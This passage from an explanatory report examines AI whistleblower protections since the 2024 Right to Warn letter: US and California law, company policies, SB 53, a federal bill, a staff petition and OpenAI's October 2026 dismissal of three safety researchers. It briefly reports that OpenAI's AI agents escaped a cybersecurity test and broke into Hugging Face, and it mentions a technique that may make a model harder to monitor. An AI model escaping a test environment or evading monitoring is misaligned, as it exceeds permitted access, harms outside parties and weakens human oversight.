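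Whistleblower law would not have helped the group much. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protected private-sector whistleblowers in general, though Congress had covered particular industries such as railways and food. The most important law for AI staff was California's, which forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. But the signers were mostly worried about dangers that broke no law, and they had gone to a newspaper. Judges could sometimes protect an employee whose dismissal violated clear public policy, but even a lawyer would have struggled to predict when.

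Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and doubted that an employee fired for confidentially telling a government agency could do anything about the firing. An employee who told a reporter would have had even less protection. Even the federal bill that senators introduced in 2025 did not cover disclosures to the media.

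Trade secret law had a similar gap. Since 2016 it has given employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

Securities rules offered firmer protection, but only for reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not for talking to the Times. The SEC forbids confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting securities violations to it, and lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers later complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. A signer who believed that OpenAI had misled its investors about safety could therefore have told the SEC, whatever her contract said.

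Labour law came closest to protecting people for acting together. The National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection" (quoted in Shahriari-Parsa, *To Protect Concerted Activity, the NLRB Should Overturn Alstate*). In one case, thirteen builders refused to work through a thunderstorm because it was unsafe, and their employer fired them on the spot, according to *Protected Concerted Activity*, published by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act. After the board's regional office found enough evidence for a hearing, the employer settled and offered them back pay and their jobs. The board narrowed its reading of the act in 2019 but had returned to a broader test by the start of 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today 2023 Year in Review* (2024).

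Unlike the builders, who were protecting themselves, the signers were mainly trying to protect the public. But some of their demands, such as an end to nondisparagement clauses and to threats against vested equity, were about working conditions. A current employee punished for supporting those demands could reasonably have argued that the support was legally protected. The cautiously worded letter was probably easier to defend under labour law than the specific charges in the interviews. According to the NLRB's *Concerted Activity*, employees can lose protection by publicly disparaging their employer's products without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute. Calling OpenAI reckless or describing a badly handled Bing test comes close to that.

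*What employers can learn from the OpenAI drama*, from the employment law firm Constangy, points out that the act generally covers only non-supervisory employees. A team leader might therefore have had no claim. An anonymous signer would also have had to show that the company knew or suspected she had signed and punished her for it.

### What became of the signatories

The named signers have mostly done well. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. Saunders testified to the US Senate in September 2024. AIWI reports that he and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models to try to work out what they have learned.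 Wainwright took a technical job at an organisation he has not named. Kumar leads an open-source project that checks software for the Ethereum blockchain, though AIWI could not establish whether he has an employer.

What happened to the signatories afterwards does not show that signing was safe. Six of the seven named signatories had already left their companies, and the seventh, Nanda, had not criticised his. Several went to organisations that share their fears about AI, where having signed may have counted in their favour. Only five former OpenAI employees put their names to the letter, while AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the company's exit agreements.

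No one can do the same check for the six anonymous signers. If OpenAI had identified one of the four current employees among them and dismissed her for some other stated reason, the public would probably not have known that she had signed. She might have preferred to keep that private, since her next employer could be another AI company.

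## What changed afterwards, and how later staff protests fared

OpenAI made its first big reform before the Right to Warn letter was published. It dropped its nondisparagement clauses in May 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign and Vox published the exit papers. Members of the group were directly involved in some of what followed, but much of it was a response to the scandal over the contracts or had separate causes.

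### The summer of 2024

In September 2024, three months after signing the letter, Saunders told the US Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He asked for stronger oversight and whistleblower protections, much as the letter had.

The SEC complaint is less clearly linked to the letter. In July 2024, according to AIWI, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law by stopping staff from warning regulators about serious AI risks. The letter's signers had also objected to those agreements, but only after Vox exposed them, and AIWI does not identify the complainants. The SEC has not said whether it acted.

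The complaint and press reports about the contracts prompted five senators to write to Altman the same month. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any term it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns. They also asked what the company was doing to keep its safety commitments and how it judged its progress. In August Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, since SEC rules do not let a company require staff to ask first.

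Anthropic changed its contracts that summer too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July that the company had been removing nondisparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said it would not enforce the old terms and that people who had signed them were free to say they had. If his date is right, the change began two weeks after Vox's first report and three days before the letter came out, so the contract scandal is a likelier cause than the letter. Anthropic explained the change only after people had started discussing its agreements in public.

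### OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy

No frontier AI company had made its whistleblowing policy public until OpenAI did so in October 2024. It said that it "has long had" the policy, which would mean that only the publication was new. AIWI plausibly links the publication to criticism of the nondisparagement clauses, though OpenAI has not given that as its reason.

OpenAI's (2024) three-page policy promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, and it left staff free to report to government agencies. But it made AI safety concerns subject to investigation mainly when someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company rule. The letter's signers had complained about the same limit in ordinary whistleblower law.

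In January, OpenAI (2026) issued a thirteen-page revision that removed much of that limit. It created a category of "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers or society, even if no one has broken a rule. The category includes gaps in testing before a launch.

The compliance team, which also runs the anonymous hotline, reviews these reports with people who know the subject. It may decide that the right managers are already dealing with the question, or pass the report to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. An employee who warns that a launch is unsafe may therefore learn only that executives have already considered the risk. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a generally favourable assessment, found no direct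 route to the board's committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. Aschenbrenner said he received a formal warning in 2023 for going to board members himself.

Some of the new wording is less favorable to whistleblowers. The 2024 version forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported a concern anonymously. The main text of the revision omits that ban, although it says the company cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify someone. The revision also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, which would cover an employee who gave a journalist confidential information about a danger. OpenAI expects employees to report misconduct by their colleagues.

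The exception is in an appendix for the European Union. Staff there may have legal protection for going to the media if they have already reported a concern and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. They may also be protected if they reasonably fear that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These conditions resemble the letter's fourth principle, disclosure to the public as a last resort. OpenAI included them because EU law requires it to, and offers nothing similar to its staff in San Francisco.

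It is unclear how far an employee could rely on the policy in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason, and AIWI found no binding language in the policy that would override this.

### What California's SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true.

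The act covers employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer on a sales product who comes across the same problem by chance might not. The danger also has to meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

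The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. If it had been in force in June 2024, it would not have protected anyone for talking to The New York Times.

The law would have helped with some of the broken promises that worried Hilton. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company whose framework promises four weeks of testing may be breaking the law if it stops after one, and a safety researcher who reports this to the attorney general now has protection that she would have lacked in 2024.

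These companies must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates on their reports and brief officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's revised policy provides the channel and opens it to all staff, but AIWI found that the policy does not commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings.

AIWI credits the letter with some influence on the act, writing that the expert report Newsom commissioned refers to the Right to Warn group's demands. AIWI does not quote the passage, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Such a reference would show that the experts knew of the letter, but not that legislators would have done less without it. California lawmakers had already included whistleblower provisions in an earlier bill, SB 1047.

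### The federal bill

Grassley's interest in OpenAI's contracts led him to introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. The bill would set a much lower bar for protection than California's. It would cover employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law.

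The bill covers reports made inside a company or to the government but, like SB 53, not those made to the press. It would void agreements that waive these rights and let employees take their claims to federal court instead of private arbitration. A worker who won could recover legal costs and double back pay.

Sayidali and colleagues give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen the danger and told a government agency, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her, because she might not have been able to name a law that the company was breaking. The bill was written to protect employees in such cases.

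In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Neither the amendment nor the original bill was known to have become law by early December 2026.

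### How the companies measure up to the four principles

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anonymous reports go to the officer in charge of that plan, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is generous, since Newsom had signed SB 53 three months earlier and AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July, with Kokotajlo's support.

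Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it reserves the anonymous channel for reports of possible breaches of its scaling policy. Someone who thinks the policy itself is too weak would have to raise that concern another way.

Google DeepMind is the hardest to judge, because by January 2026 it had not published a full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Google and OpenAI 7 out of 10 each on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. Anthropic got 10 for saying explicitly that neither confidentiality nor nondisparagement agreements can prevent such reports.

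| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism, no threat to vested equity | Mostly met, but mutual agreements remained in force | Mostly met | Unclear |
| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly met: a company hotline and freedom to approach regulators, but no independent body | Partly met: an anonymous channel, but only for breaches of its scaling policy | Too little published to judge |
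| 3. Freedom to raise concerns openly, including in public | Partly met: internal debate and reports to government, but not confidential information given to the press | Internal forum, but no published promise about the public | Too little published to judge |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure as a last resort | Not met, except where EU law applies | No published commitment | No published commitment |

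The companies have moved furthest on the first principle, which requires the smallest concession because their confidentiality agreements still cover whatever outsiders do not know. None of the three has voluntarily adopted the fourth principle, which would loosen their control over that information.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 staff of the leading AI companies published a much larger petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this kind of work. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day and later reached 1,171. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that some 394 of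 the signatures came from the company's staff.

The Right to Warn group had eleven signers from OpenAI, six of them anonymous. The signers of a later petition included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies officially endorsed that petition, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), so their employees who signed it were agreeing with their bosses.

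She was also asking them for very little. The signatories wanted governments to make slowing down possible, arguing that no company or country would do it alone. They did not call for a pause, accuse any company of breaking a promise, or disclose anything confidential.

Individual signatories could still be blunt. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Kokotajlo had used similar language about a race in 2024, but he blamed OpenAI, while Gao blamed a contest that no single participant was willing to leave. Gao's comment supports Achiam's claim that OpenAI staff can voice general fears about AI, but neither the comment nor the size of the petition shows whether they can safely criticise a particular decision by their employer.

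Six weeks later, in September, Jacob Coxon took the older approach of resigning and speaking out alone. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he resigned from Anthropic he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the city council's speaker had asked him to testify in October. Coxon was heard without the help of a newspaper or a group, but the charges quoted from his posts were general, and he had given up his job before making them.

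### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the three, she had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

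OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

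Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that people can continue to follow AI models' written reasoning and notice when it goes wrong. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said the company complained that she had opened an executive's email. She said that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

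In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October, the three said they had acted within the working norms of the time, when staff were drafting rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September on a technique behind an OpenAI model that might make the model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" and feared that this had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

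Outsiders cannot settle the dispute while OpenAI withholds its evidence. The three have an obvious interest in their version, and an employer may have sound legal reasons for saying little about a dismissal. But the three have given details that OpenAI could contradict, and it has replied only in general terms. Their evidence for a chilling effect is weaker, since it is only their impression of former colleagues. Still, keeping the reasons for a dismissal secret makes such fear more likely, whatever the reasons were.

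The protections introduced since 2024 would have done little for Korbak even if his account is entirely right. OpenAI's policy covers concerns that staff raise internally or with public authorities, so it does not cover reports to METR, a private nonprofit. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the parties to whom staff can make protected disclosures either. The Right to Warn signers had asked for a protected way to raise concerns with an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and METR fits that description fairly well. Korbak could talk to METR because OpenAI had assigned him to, and OpenAI also decided whether he had done so properly.

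Balesni's defence, that he had taken out the sensitive parts before sharing anything, is the one Aschenbrenner gave in 2024.

About a week after they were dismissed, all three publicly criticised OpenAI under their own names. Their letter mentions neither a nondisparagement clause nor any threat to their equity. Someone who had signed the company's exit papers in early 2024, by contrast, could have lost all their vested equity for publishing the same letter.

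The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or give outside auditors less access. They urged the company to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like that of employees.
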